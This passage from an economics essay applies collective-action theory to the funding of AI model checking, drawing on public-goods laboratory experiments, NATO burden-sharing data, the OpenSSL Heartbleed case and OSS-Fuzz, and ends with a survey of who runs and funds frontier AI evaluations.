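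To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four AI models for three assessments each. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical group of software firms and don't cover how much verification would reduce diversion.

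Huang and colleagues cite experiments and field studies showing that people often rely more on AI advice for harder tasks, even when the AI is less accurate on them, and check less carefully under time pressure. These findings don't confirm their basic model, in which a less accurate AI system gives the worker more reason to check, all else equal. Their thresholds of 26% and 4% come from numbers chosen for illustration, as do all the probabilities in Cheredina and Lukyanov's examples.

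None of the four papers measures how much a small user's first hours of checking cost compared with a large actor's, although the difference can determine whether small users check at all. A developer could get some evidence by comparing the faults customers report from their everyday work with those its paid testers find, and dividing each programme's cost by the number of new faults it finds.

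## Laboratory experiments with unequal stakes

Olson's theory is hard to test on real organisations because nobody knows exactly how much each one gains from a collective good or what total contribution would be best. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both. In the standard public-goods experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. A token in the pot earns more for the group than a kept token would, but usually less for the person who contributed it, because everyone shares the return. Participants take home their earnings in cash. Experimenters can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum from the returns, so they can measure the shortfall exactly.

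When all members gain equally, in the usual equilibrium nobody contributes anything. The experimenter creates one of Olson's privileged groups by giving one member such a large return that contributing is profitable even if the others contribute nothing.

### Groups in which one member gains by paying alone

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, report experiments conducted by telephone and post, mostly with high-school pupils in Madison, Wisconsin. In the basic version, 32 pupils each decided, as one member of a group of 80, how many of their 225 tokens to keep and how many to put in a shared pot. A kept token earned 1 cent. A token in the pot earned the group about 2.2 cents, of which less than 0.03 cents went back to the contributor. The pupils contributed 42% of their tokens, although most of the experts Marwell and Ames consulted said that, in theory,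 people in such a group would contribute nothing.

In another experiment, the groups had four members, and some pupils had a large enough share of the return to profit from contributing even if no one else did. They contributed 87% of their tokens, and the other pupils contributed about 60%. Marwell and Ames don't give group totals. If each group had one high-stake member and everyone had the same number of tokens, the total would be about 67% of the optimum, which was for everyone to contribute all their tokens.

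The equilibrium is less clear because the pot returned almost nothing until it held about 44% of the group's tokens. Many high-stake pupils had too few tokens to reach that threshold alone, so contributing was not always their best choice. But there is no sign that the low-stake pupils left the contributing to them. In groups of 80 with the same kind of threshold, where nobody could profit from contributing alone, the average contribution was 51%.

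These pupils made only one decision, and people tend to pay less as they gain experience. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, kept 81 participants at the University of Amsterdam in the same groups of three for ten periods. Some groups had equal stakes and others unequal. Everyone received 20 tokens in each period. In the unequal groups, each token paid into the pot returned 1.5 tokens to one member and 0.5 to each of the other two. The high-stake member earned most by paying in all 20 tokens and the others by paying in none, so the equilibrium total was 20. The group as a whole would have earned most at 60.

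The unequal groups contributed an average of 26.0 tokens, with 17.0 from the high-stake member and 4.5 from each of the others. The equal groups, where each token returned 0.5 to everyone, averaged only 12.6. Olson was therefore right that a group does better when one member has a lot to gain. He was also roughly right about how much better, since the unequal groups' contributions had fallen to 20.4 by the last period, almost exactly the equilibrium total.

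The low-stake members kept 31 of the 34 tokens missing from the optimum. The high-stake member kept the other 3, which is harder to explain because each token would have earned its owner 1.5 in the pot and only 1 outside it. Reuben and Riedl found that high-stake members contributed less after periods in which the others had contributed little, so they were partly *conditional cooperators*, people who are willing to contribute as long as others do. They contributed more again in the last period, when holding back could no longer influence anyone.

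The high-stake members were barely exploited. They supplied 65% of the payments and received 60% of the return, a much smaller disproportion than Olson's theory predicts. They also earned 42.0 tokens per period, compared with 28.5 for each of the others. If everyone had followed the theory, all three members would have earned 30 tokens.

### Punishment in unequal groups

In half of their treatments, Reuben and Riedl let members punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. A member could spend one token to take three away from another member. A selfish person would never do this, but many participants did, and the threat made people contribute more.

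In equal groups, punishment raised the average total from 12.6 tokens to 47.2. In unequal groups, it raised the total only from 26.0 to 37.1, with 18.4 coming from the high-stake member and 9.3 from each of the others, so unequal groups no longer contributed more than equal ones. The additional payments in unequal groups were worth about 5.5 tokens per member in each period, but punishment used up most of this gain, and average earnings rose by only 0.6. High-stake members ended up with more than before and low-stake members with less.

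Punishment worked badly in the unequal groups partly because high-stake members didn't aim it well. They punished about as often as the others did, but the amount they took from someone depended little on how much that person had paid. Also, after being punished, low-stake members who had paid nothing raised their payments only about half as much as similar members of equal groups did. Reuben and Riedl suggest that these low-stake members may not have felt they deserved the punishment. Every token they paid cost them money and widened the gap between their earnings and those of the high-stake member. A small company might react the same way if a large AI developer demanded that it help pay for checking the developer's own product.

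Other experiments suggest that people dislike paying for something that mainly benefits somebody else. In *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, participants who could pay into two pots gave more to one that returned the same amount to everyone than to one that favoured some members. But *The poor, the rich and the middle class* (2025), which varied members' returns together with their starting tokens, found no significant differences between treatments when people played only once.

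*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), the largest recent experiment on inequality, tested more than 1,600 people who differed in how many tokens they had and in how much each token added to the pot. When returns rose in proportion to contributions, groups did best if the more productive members also had more tokens. When the pot paid out only above a threshold, unequal endowments lowered total earnings, possibly because members disagreed about how much each should contribute. Everyone got the same return from the pot, so for AI checking the experiment is evidence about who should hold the budget rather than about who has the most at stake.

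### Paying in turn

In Reuben and Riedl's game, the tenth token in the pot is worth as much as the first. The high-stake member should therefore contribute every token whatever the others do, so the game can't be used to test whether one member's contributions crowd out another's. In tests of Varian's theory, each added token is worth less than the one before, so each player has a target for the total, as the users of a shared model do.

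Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, recruited 126 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. They played in pairs for 14 rounds, changing partners between rounds. One player's target was 9 units and the other's was 8, so their stakes were nearly equal. The experiment in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* used 192 students at the University of Nottingham, who also changed partners. The stakes differed more in this experiment. The high-stake player's target was 15 tokens, and the low-stake player's was 6 in half of the treatments and 2 in the rest.

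The table gives average payments over all rounds, with the high-stake player's payment first in each pair. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the payments because of rounding.

| Targets | Who pays first | Predicted payments | Actual payments | Actual total | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | Both at once | 9 and 0 | 4.4 and 4.1 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 9 and 8 | High-stake player | 0 and 8 | 3.1 and 4.0 | 7.2 | 17 |
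| 15 and 6 | Both at once | 15 and 0 | 10.5 and 3.8 | 14.3 | 22–23 |
| 15 and 6 | Low-stake player | 15 and 0 | 9.4 and 4.0 | 13.3 | 22–23 |
| 15 and 6 | High-stake player | 0 and 6 | 7.7 and 2.5 | 10.2 | 22–23 |
| 15 and 2 | Both at once | 15 and 0 | 12.0 and 2.5 | 14.5 | About 22 |
| 15 and 2 | Low-stake player | 15 and 0 | 10.2 and 4.2 | 14.4 | About 22 |
| 15 and 2 | High-stake player | 15 and 0 | 13.1 and 1.0 | 14.1 | About 22 |

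With targets of 15 and 6, the total fell from 14.3 tokens to 10.2 when the high-stake player went first, as Varian predicted, but the drop was less than half of the predicted 9. With targets of 15 and 2, where the high-stake player can't profitably leave the job to the other, the order made almost no difference to the total, also as predicted. The Wisconsin students contributed somewhat less when they took turns, but most of that difference disappeared by the last five rounds.

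The theory did worse at predicting who would pay. When the Wisconsin students decided simultaneously, they split the cost almost equally, although the theory predicted that one of them would pay for everything. In the Nottingham game with targets of 15 and 6, only 4% of pairs who decided simultaneously ended up with the predicted split. High-stake players earned less when they went first (1,203 points on average) than when both players decided simultaneously (1,289), whereas the theory predicted a rise from 1,150 to 1,340.

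### How second players answered low payments

Going first was less profitable than expected partly because second players could retaliate. If the first Wisconsin player paid nothing, the second could either buy 8 units and earn 35 cents, leaving the first with $1.14, or also pay nothing, leaving both with nothing. About 31% of second players in this position paid nothing, giving up 35 cents to deprive their partner of $1.14.

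Such punishment was common in Nottingham too. When the low-stake player went first in the game with targets of 15 and 6, high-stake players paid less than their most profitable amount in 49% of games, exactly that amount in 25%, and more in 26%. When the high-stake player went first, low-stake players paid less than their most profitable amount in only 9% of games, though they often could not pay less, because the most profitable reply is already zero once the first player has paid 6 tokens or more. Across these two versions, 65% of punishments followed a first payment of 0 to 2 tokens. Punishment became more common as players gained experience, so confusion is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

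Second players were less willing to reward generosity. In Wisconsin, their median reply to the largest first payments was zero. This helps explain why the theory worked best in the last row of the table. The high-stake player went first and paid nearly everything, and a fairer split would have required the low-stake player to pay voluntarily afterwards. By the last five rounds, high-stake players were paying 13.7 tokens and low-stake players 0.4. An AI developer is in a similar position if it has far more at stake than any of its customers and tests its model before they receive it.

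People also accepted free-riding when there was no sensible way to share the work. In a third version of the Wisconsin game, only the larger of the two payments counted, as in best-shot checking. The first player again did best by paying nothing. In the last five rounds, 61% of pairs reached exactly the outcome the theory predicted, compared with 17% when payments added up and the players took turns. When the first player paid nothing, the second did the same only 11% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues argue that a selfish first move seems less offensive when the rules make it hard to be fair. If they are right, users may resent a company less for leaving someone else to find an error in a proof than for refusing to share the work of a long programme of tests.

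### Choosing when to pay

Real organisations can often choose when to commit. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, let players choose when to make their payments in two versions of Varian's game. In both, players avoided the harmful order in which the person with more at stake commits early to paying little. They tended to delay, even when they could have pushed the cost onto their partner by committing early. As a result, most pairs paid at the same time.

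Evidence from players with unequal incomes is less consistent. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, reported that the amounts people paid fit the theory but their choices of timing did not. Poorer players preferred to go first and richer ones to go second. But in the abstract of the version published later, Itaya and colleagues describe their results as experimentally confirmed.

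An early payment can also encourage others. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, combined the results of experiments in which group members saw a leader's payment before choosing their own. Groups with a leader paid more than groups whose members all decided at once, and the difference persisted. This doesn't contradict Varian, because in the usual leadership game a leader's payment doesn't make the next payment less valuable. Early checking does make later checking less valuable: although a developer that publishes its test results early may encourage its customers to do their share, it also leaves them fewer faults worth looking for.

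### Does the high-stake member fill the gap?

The experiments contain evidence of both crowding out and conditional cooperation. With complete crowding out, the high-stake member would make up for every token the others held back, whereas a conditional cooperator would hold back too.

In the three Nottingham treatments with targets of 15 and 2, low-stake players contributed an average of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.2 tokens, while high-stake players contributed 13.1, 12.0 and 10.2. The total stayed between 14.1 and 14.5, as complete crowding out implies. But the order of play also changed between these treatments, so the results don't cleanly measure how high-stake players respond to free-riding.

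The results are less favourable when the high-stake player goes second and can see what the other has paid. With targets of 15 and 6, low-stake players who went first paid 4.0 tokens on average over the whole experiment but only 2.4 in the last five rounds. Under complete crowding out, high-stake players would have made up the difference by paying 1.6 tokens more in those rounds. They paid 0.3 less, and the total dropped to 11.5. With targets of 15 and 2, low-stake players who went first cut their payments by 1.9 tokens, and high-stake players made up only 0.6.

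So, contrary to the simple theory, free-riding can lower the total when the member with the most at stake notices and resents it. The effect is limited because high-stake members still have a strong financial reason to contribute. In Reuben and Riedl's groups without punishment, they contributed 85% of the amount that would have been most profitable for them. If the large actor in the example of 76 users held back to the same degree, it would do about 4,110 hours of checking instead of 4,828, and the remaining harm would roughly double, from $800,000 to $1.6 million. Most of the shortfall in hours would still occur because the large actor ignores the benefits to others.

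### From students to companies and governments

These experiments are good evidence about causes. The Nottingham students faced the same payoffs whichever player went first, so their totals must have changed because of the order of play, not because of some difference between large and small organisations. No study of real companies could separate these two explanations as cleanly.

The amounts people pay are much less likely to carry over outside the laboratory. Participants in Amsterdam, Nottingham and Wisconsin typically earned between $12 and $20 for about an hour, and few people mind forgoing 35 cents to make a point. When Marwell and Ames multiplied the value of each token by five, payments fell from 42% to between 28% and 35%. First-year graduate students in economics paid only 20%. Managers who spend shareholders' money and have to justify their budgets may behave more like the economics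 students than like the high-school pupils. If so, conditional cooperation would be weaker in companies, and Olson's equilibrium would be a better guide.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The students were anonymous, and in the tests of Varian's theory they changed partners every round. Companies and governments deal with each other for years, and they can respond to free-riding by withholding test results, raising prices or ending a contract. These responses may cost them less than punishment cost the students, or even be profitable. A government may also refuse to pay for reasons that no token game includes, such as voters' objections to subsidising foreign companies.

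The students also knew exactly how much the next token would return to each player, but nobody knows in advance how much harm another hour of testing will prevent. A company that contributes nothing can claim it saw no need for more checking, and its partners may be unable to tell whether it is free-riding. Punishment and conditional cooperation both depend on knowing who is free-riding.

The stakes in these experiments were also less unequal than in many groups of AI users. In the most unequal Nottingham game, the low-stake player still had 37% of the pair's total stake, compared with 1% for each small user in the example. Each person's payment is also easy to notice in a group of two or three. Marwell and Ames tested groups of 80 in which some members received 2.25% of the return and others 0.92%, and the difference had little consistent effect on payments. But nobody in those groups could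 gain by paying alone, so the groups had no large actor. An experiment with groups of 76, in which one member had 25% of the stake and the other 75 had 1% each, would test Olson's claim more closely.

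## Evidence from military alliances and shared software

Economists have been testing Olson's claim on NATO for sixty years. The United States produces about half of the alliance's combined income, which makes NATO far more unequal than any group studied in the laboratory. Open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect for free, has been studied for less time but is more like shared AI models, because in both cases the collective good is the work of checking.

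### Fourteen allies in 1964

The story of Big and Little Atlantis implies that larger allies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this by ranking 14 NATO members by their 1964 national product and again by the share of it they spent on defence. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.49 here, and chance alone would produce a correlation that high less than 5% of the time. The United States spent 9.0%, Britain 7.0% and France 6.7%, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States had 60% of the 14 members' combined national product and paid 71% of their combined defence budgets.

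Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries and the second-highest defence share, 7.7%, because of its war in Angola. Without Portugal the correlation rises to 0.73, but excluding a case that doesn't fit after seeing the results would make any theory look stronger.

Larger allies also tended to be richer per person, which might have explained their higher spending. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for income per person and found that the link between size and defence share was no weaker. They found a similar pattern among 97 members of the United Nations, where larger countries came closer to paying their assigned quotas (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.77 in 1960 but only 0.44 in 1962, too low to rule out chance with only 12 donor countries.

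Their best evidence comes from a part of NATO's budget with a different payment rule. The allies shared the cost of pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure by agreed percentages, so each ally paid only a fraction of the cost of any addition. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the allies' income and 74% of their military budgets, but it paid 37% of the infrastructure costs. The smaller allies devoted larger shares of their income to infrastructure than the larger ones (a correlation of −0.54). The same countries behaved differently when each had to pay only part of the cost of the next unit, as Olson's theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave the smaller allies other reasons to pay.

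NATO still uses such a formula for its common funds, which came to about €4.6 billion in 2025. The United States pays about 14.9% of them, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), though Airforce Technology reports that it has 52% of the allies' GDP. But the common funds are less than half a percent of the allies' defence spending, and the allies have never agreed to pay for their main forces by formula.

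### Why the pattern faded and returned

The link between size and defence share did not last. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) surveys earlier tests and reports significant correlations for the years up to 1966 and almost none afterwards. When Sandler and Murdoch extended the test to 1988–99, the correlation fell from 0.31 in 1988 to 0.05 by 1996. No value in that period was statistically significant.

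They attribute the change to military doctrine. Until 1966 NATO relied mainly on the American threat of nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack. This threat was close to a pure collective good, since it could protect fifteen allies as well as it could protect one. In 1967 NATO adopted a doctrine called *flexible response*, which gave ordinary troops a larger role. Troops who guard one stretch of border leave another uncovered, and an ally that neglected its own forces might invite an attack. Countries also use their armies for purely national purposes, as Britain did in the Falklands and Greece and Turkey did in Cyprus. Small allies therefore had more reason to pay for their own defence.

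*The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO* (Oneal, 1990) also discusses Greece, Turkey and Portugal, and found that they had increasingly spent money on private aims. But Oneal thought that NATO still mainly produced a fairly pure collective good, and that the other European allies had begun to share the cost because they were cooperating more in general. A falling correlation between size and spending fits both accounts, but they would have different lessons for AI checking. Small members pay in one account because the good has become more private, and in the other because they have learned to work together.

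In 2000, Sandler and Murdoch predicted that large allies would again carry a disproportionate load as NATO took on peacekeeping abroad and weapons became more advanced. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* found almost no sign of this until 2010, the last year it covered. Kim and Sandler's *NATO at 70* (2020) found clear evidence of it for 2011–2017.

Another of Sandler and Murdoch's forecasts was inaccurate. They calculated that admitting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to NATO would make burden-sharing more unequal, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP on defense. The three countries joined in 2004 and now spend a larger share than any other ally.

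### NATO's figures for 2026

NATO published new defence spending estimates in July 2026. The table compares them with the 1964 figures for the allies whose exact shares appear in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026) and Lusa's *NATO estimates national defence spending at 2.01% of GDP* (2026). The 1964 figures are shares of gross national product and the new ones are shares of GDP, which makes little difference here.

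| Ally | Defence share, 1964 | Defence share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Poland | Not a member | 4.7% |
| Portugal | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Lithuania | Not a member | 5.3% |
| Slovenia | Not a member | 1.6% |
| Latvia | Not a member | 4.9% |
| Estonia | Not a member | 5.1% |

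Among these 11 allies, the rank correlation between economic size and defence share is about −0.4, so those with smaller economies tend to spend a larger share. This sample exaggerates the reversal because it includes the five highest spenders, four of which have small or medium-sized economies. But ICDS also gives ranges for the other allies' shares. Even if larger economies always spent larger shares within each range, the correlation across all 31 allies with armed forces would be only about 0.4. The true correlation must be lower than that, and so lower than in 1964.

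The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reports that the countries closest to Russia have increased their spending fastest. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected something similar, since a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a larger country far away. In *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods*, Zoroğlu (2025) used each European ally's GDP, population and closeness to Russia to estimate its benefit, and found that this estimate matched actual spending better than the usual measures did.

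In Olson's terms, Lithuania has a larger stake than its income suggests. This reconciles the theory with the 2026 figures but also makes it harder to refute. If an ally's spending counts as evidence of its stake, no pattern of spending could contradict the claim that stakes determine who pays.

The United States still pays more than its share of the alliance's GDP. ICDS reports that it will spend $850 billion in 2026 and the other allies $634 billion, which makes the American share 57%. Dividing each sum by the share of GDP it represents shows that the United States has about 52% of the alliance's GDP. In 1964 it had 60% of the income and paid 71% of the cost.

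According to CSIS, the European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by 54% after inflation between 2022 and 2025, while American spending also grew, by nearly $59 billion. If crowding out had been complete, the other allies would have spent less as the United States spent more. Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to have made almost every ally want more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser had already argued that in a major war or acute insecurity, a country may keep up its own effort however much its allies do, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew.

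### Who pays, and how much is missing

None of these figures shows how far the alliance falls short of its social optimum, because nobody can observe what another billion dollars of defence is worth to 32 countries. In 2026 the allies will spend about 2.9% of their combined GDP on defence, which is 43% more than the 2% target they set in 2014 and 18% less than the 3.5% they have promised to reach by 2035. They set both targets through political bargaining, and replaced the lower one with the higher within eleven years.

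Olson and Zeckhauser mention that NATO had repeatedly failed to raise the number of divisions its own members called necessary, which is closer to direct evidence of a shortfall. But a government that expects others to supply most of the troops has little reason to keep its requests modest. Spending is also an imperfect measure of protection, since NATO's (2026) definition includes the pensions of retired soldiers.

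Researchers have to estimate the benefits as well. For the 1990s, Sandler and Murdoch averaged each ally's share of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, weighting the three equally because they couldn't know what each ally cared about. They found no systematic difference between these benefit shares and the allies' shares of spending. But a group can divide the burden in proportion to benefits and still provide too little of the good. In the earlier example with rising costs, every user checked in proportion to its stake, and the group did only 60% of the optimal hours. NATO's figures are therefore useful evidence about who pays for a collective good, but they can't be used to estimate how far the checking of an AI model will fall short.

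### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that companies build into websites, phones and network equipment to encrypt internet traffic. In April 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, independently reported a flaw in it, called Heartbleed. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Netcraft, a British internet research company, estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. The faulty code had been in public releases for two years, and anyone could have inspected it.

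Few people had been paid to check OpenSSL's code. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money as president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote that month that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, though never over $1 million a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. In the week after the flaw became public, about 200 donors gave about $9,000 in total.

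This is a worse outcome than Olson's theory would predict. Some of the largest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, and one more engineer would have cost any of them very little. OpenSSL's users should therefore have formed what Olson calls a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone.

One possible reason they did not is that several companies had large stakes, so each could assume another was already doing the work. Another is that none of them knew how much harm undiscovered faults could cause. A company that has never suffered a serious fault in a piece of shared software may see almost no benefit in checking it. Some checking also took place out of public view. Google had maintained dozens of its own modifications to OpenSSL for years, and one of its staff found Heartbleed.

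Less than three weeks after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The pledges came to more than $1 million a year, hundreds of times what OpenSSL had been receiving in donations, though other projects shared the money. Some of the fund's first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported an audit of the code.

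The companies had used OpenSSL for years before they paid. Heartbleed showed them how large a stake they already had in it, much as the invasion of Ukraine did for NATO's members. They also divided the cost differently than Olson predicted, since companies of very different sizes made the same minimum pledge and no single company paid for the others. Good publicity may have been part of what they got in return, since the fund announced its backers by name.

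In June 2014 Google also announced BoringSSL, its own variant of OpenSSL, which made its products less dependent on the shared version. It promised to keep supporting the fund and sharing fixes, but a large user with its own copy has less to lose from faults in the shared one. If Google had stopped sharing what it found, the largest stake among the remaining users would have been smaller and, by Olson's reasoning, they would have done less checking.

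### What Google's testing service found

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source code. It uses *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. Google cited Heartbleed as a bug that fuzzing could prevent, and the journalist Hanno Böck had shown in 2015 that fuzzing would have found it.

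Google supplies the computers. Each project's *maintainers* are the volunteers or employees who look after its code. They or other contributors write fuzz targets, short programs that connect the project to the tests. The service reports any fault to the maintainers privately and normally publishes it after 90 days, or sooner if they repair it. To qualify, a project must have many users or be important to the internet's infrastructure.

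By May 2025, the service had helped people find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google. Google benefits because its products, such as Chrome and Android, contain a lot of open-source code. Every other company that uses the same code also gets the repairs for free.

The known spending covers only part of the cost. Google said in 2023 that it had paid more than $600,000 in rewards to people who connected projects to the service, and it raised the largest reward to $30,000 per project. The computers and engineers needed to run the service presumably cost far more, so dividing the rewards by the number of faults would make the checking look much cheaper than it was.

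Faults kept turning up after years of testing. In November 2024 Google reported that fuzz targets written with the help of AI had found 26 new vulnerabilities. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, in code that the existing fuzz targets could not reach. A single case can't show how the rate of discovery changes over time, but this one fits the earlier finding that hard-to-find faults can survive long after checkers have removed the easy ones.

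### Whether smaller companies checked less

If Google's testing had crowded out other checking, smaller companies would have cut their own as the service grew. No study seems to have measured this. OpenSSL received so little money before Heartbleed that these companies can't have been paying for much checking of it that they later withdrew. They may have tested the library inside their own products, but little of that work is publicly recorded.

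OSS-Fuzz gives maintainers more to do, because somebody has to write the fuzz targets and fix the bugs. Ding and Le Goues, of Carnegie Mellon University, studied 23,907 bugs that the service had found in 316 projects by 2021, and reported that developers often fixed them quickly. For these developers, Google's hours and their own were complements, meaning that more of one made the other more useful, whereas the theory of crowding out deals with hours that can replace one another.

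A company that only uses the code gets the repaired version when it updates, so it has less reason than before to look for crashes itself. A researcher could test whether such companies cut back by counting the faults they reported to each project before and after the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Comparing the change with that in similar projects that had not yet joined would help estimate what would have happened anyway.

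### Finding faults faster than people repair them

AI has made finding software flaws much cheaper, and repairs have not kept up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of that ledger by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

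Some of the rest may be recent reports, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet show as fixed, so the percentage will probably rise. But until somebody fixes a flaw, finding it does little to help the software's users, and publishing it can help attackers.

The example of 76 users assumes that somebody acts on every finding. Suppose people repaired only 4.3% of the faults found, chosen without regard to how harmful they were. After 4,828 hours of checking, the users would still suffer about $96 million of the original $100 million in harm. But the large actor would stop after about 1,670 hours, because each hour would now save it only 4.3% as much as before.

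In the basic model, the total amount of checking stays the same when small users do none. Repair is different if only the small parties can do it. If they don't, the large actor's findings are less valuable, so it looks for fewer faults. It would then do better to spend some of its money on repairs, by writing corrections itself or paying maintainers to review them, because finding more faults would only add to the backlog.

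### How closely these cases resemble AI checking

NATO's members, like the users of a shared model, have separate budgets, include one dominant member, and produce a benefit that is hard to withhold from those who pay little. NATO's history also suggests that how users divide the burden of checking depends as much on the kind of checking as on the users' sizes. Publishing a fault in a model helps all its users, just as the nuclear threat protected every NATO member at once. When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, the hospital itself gets most of the benefit, as a country does from a garrison on its own border. Small users can therefore be expected to pay for more of this local testing themselves.

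The comparison between military allies and users of a shared AI model fails because allies know one another, meet every year and publish their spending. Most users don't know who the other users are or whether they check anything. An unhappy customer can also switch to another model more easily than a country can change its neighbours. An AI developer makes and profits from the faulty product, whereas no ally created the danger that the alliance guards against.

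OpenSSL is a closer comparison to a shared AI model than a military alliance is. A single fault affected users everywhere, and each of them could assume that somebody else had checked the code. But OpenSSL had no owner with large revenues to protect. The developer of a commercial model does, and is unlikely to leave its product with a single full-time engineer, as OpenSSL was. The comparison is better for models that anyone can download and run, particularly those no longer maintained by the organisation that released them.

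OSS-Fuzz shows that a large actor will pay for checking that others use for free. But the faults it looks for are unusually easy to recognise, because a computer can detect when a program crashes. It took three physicians to decide whether ChatGPT Health had understated how urgently a patient needed care. An hour of checking AI may therefore cost far more than an hour of checking software, and checkers may disagree about what they have found.

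Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. A programmer can often correct a memory error by changing a few lines, then confirm that the same input no longer causes a crash. Developers usually correct a model by further training, which may fix the examples a checker reported but leave similar ones wrong, or change answers that used to be right. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for thousands of maintainers. If it decides not to act on a report, though, nobody else can make the repair.

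## Who checks shared AI models and who pays

Developers run most of the evaluations they report for their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. It traces every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

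Olson would expect the party with the largest stake to do most of the work, but 68% is a share of evaluations, not of hours or money. An automated test that runs overnight counts as much as a study that takes experts months. Developers also decide what goes into a system card, so the count misses any internal tests they don't publish. It also misses checks that outsiders run after a release, as the Mount Sinai team did with ChatGPT Health. Including the unpublished tests would raise the 68%, and including the outsiders' checks would lower it.

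Some checks are hard to assign to either side. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025) that developing an evaluation can be hard to separate from conducting it. For instance, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks that it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One grant can also support several checkers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reported that the British and American government institutes had both used tests it paid for to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

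### How much outside testers can do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists only a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. These organisations often concentrate on particular risks, such as whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025), tests of general capability are widespread, but tests for bias, privacy and effects on workers are uneven.

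In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), outside testers said that some of them now get days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its cap on requests before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side".

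Tests are also getting more expensive to build. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One flaw would cost as much as 250 to 500 hours of checking at the $200 an hour assumed in the example of 76 users. A small evaluator may be unable to pay that up front, even if the finished test would be worth far more to the model's users.

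Before a model is released, its developer decides who may test it and for how long. The example leaves this out, because it also assumes that anyone with $200 can buy an hour of checking. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make these arrangements easier to compare. At the lowest level, testers can only send the model inputs and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At the highest, they can examine its internals and get comprehensive information.

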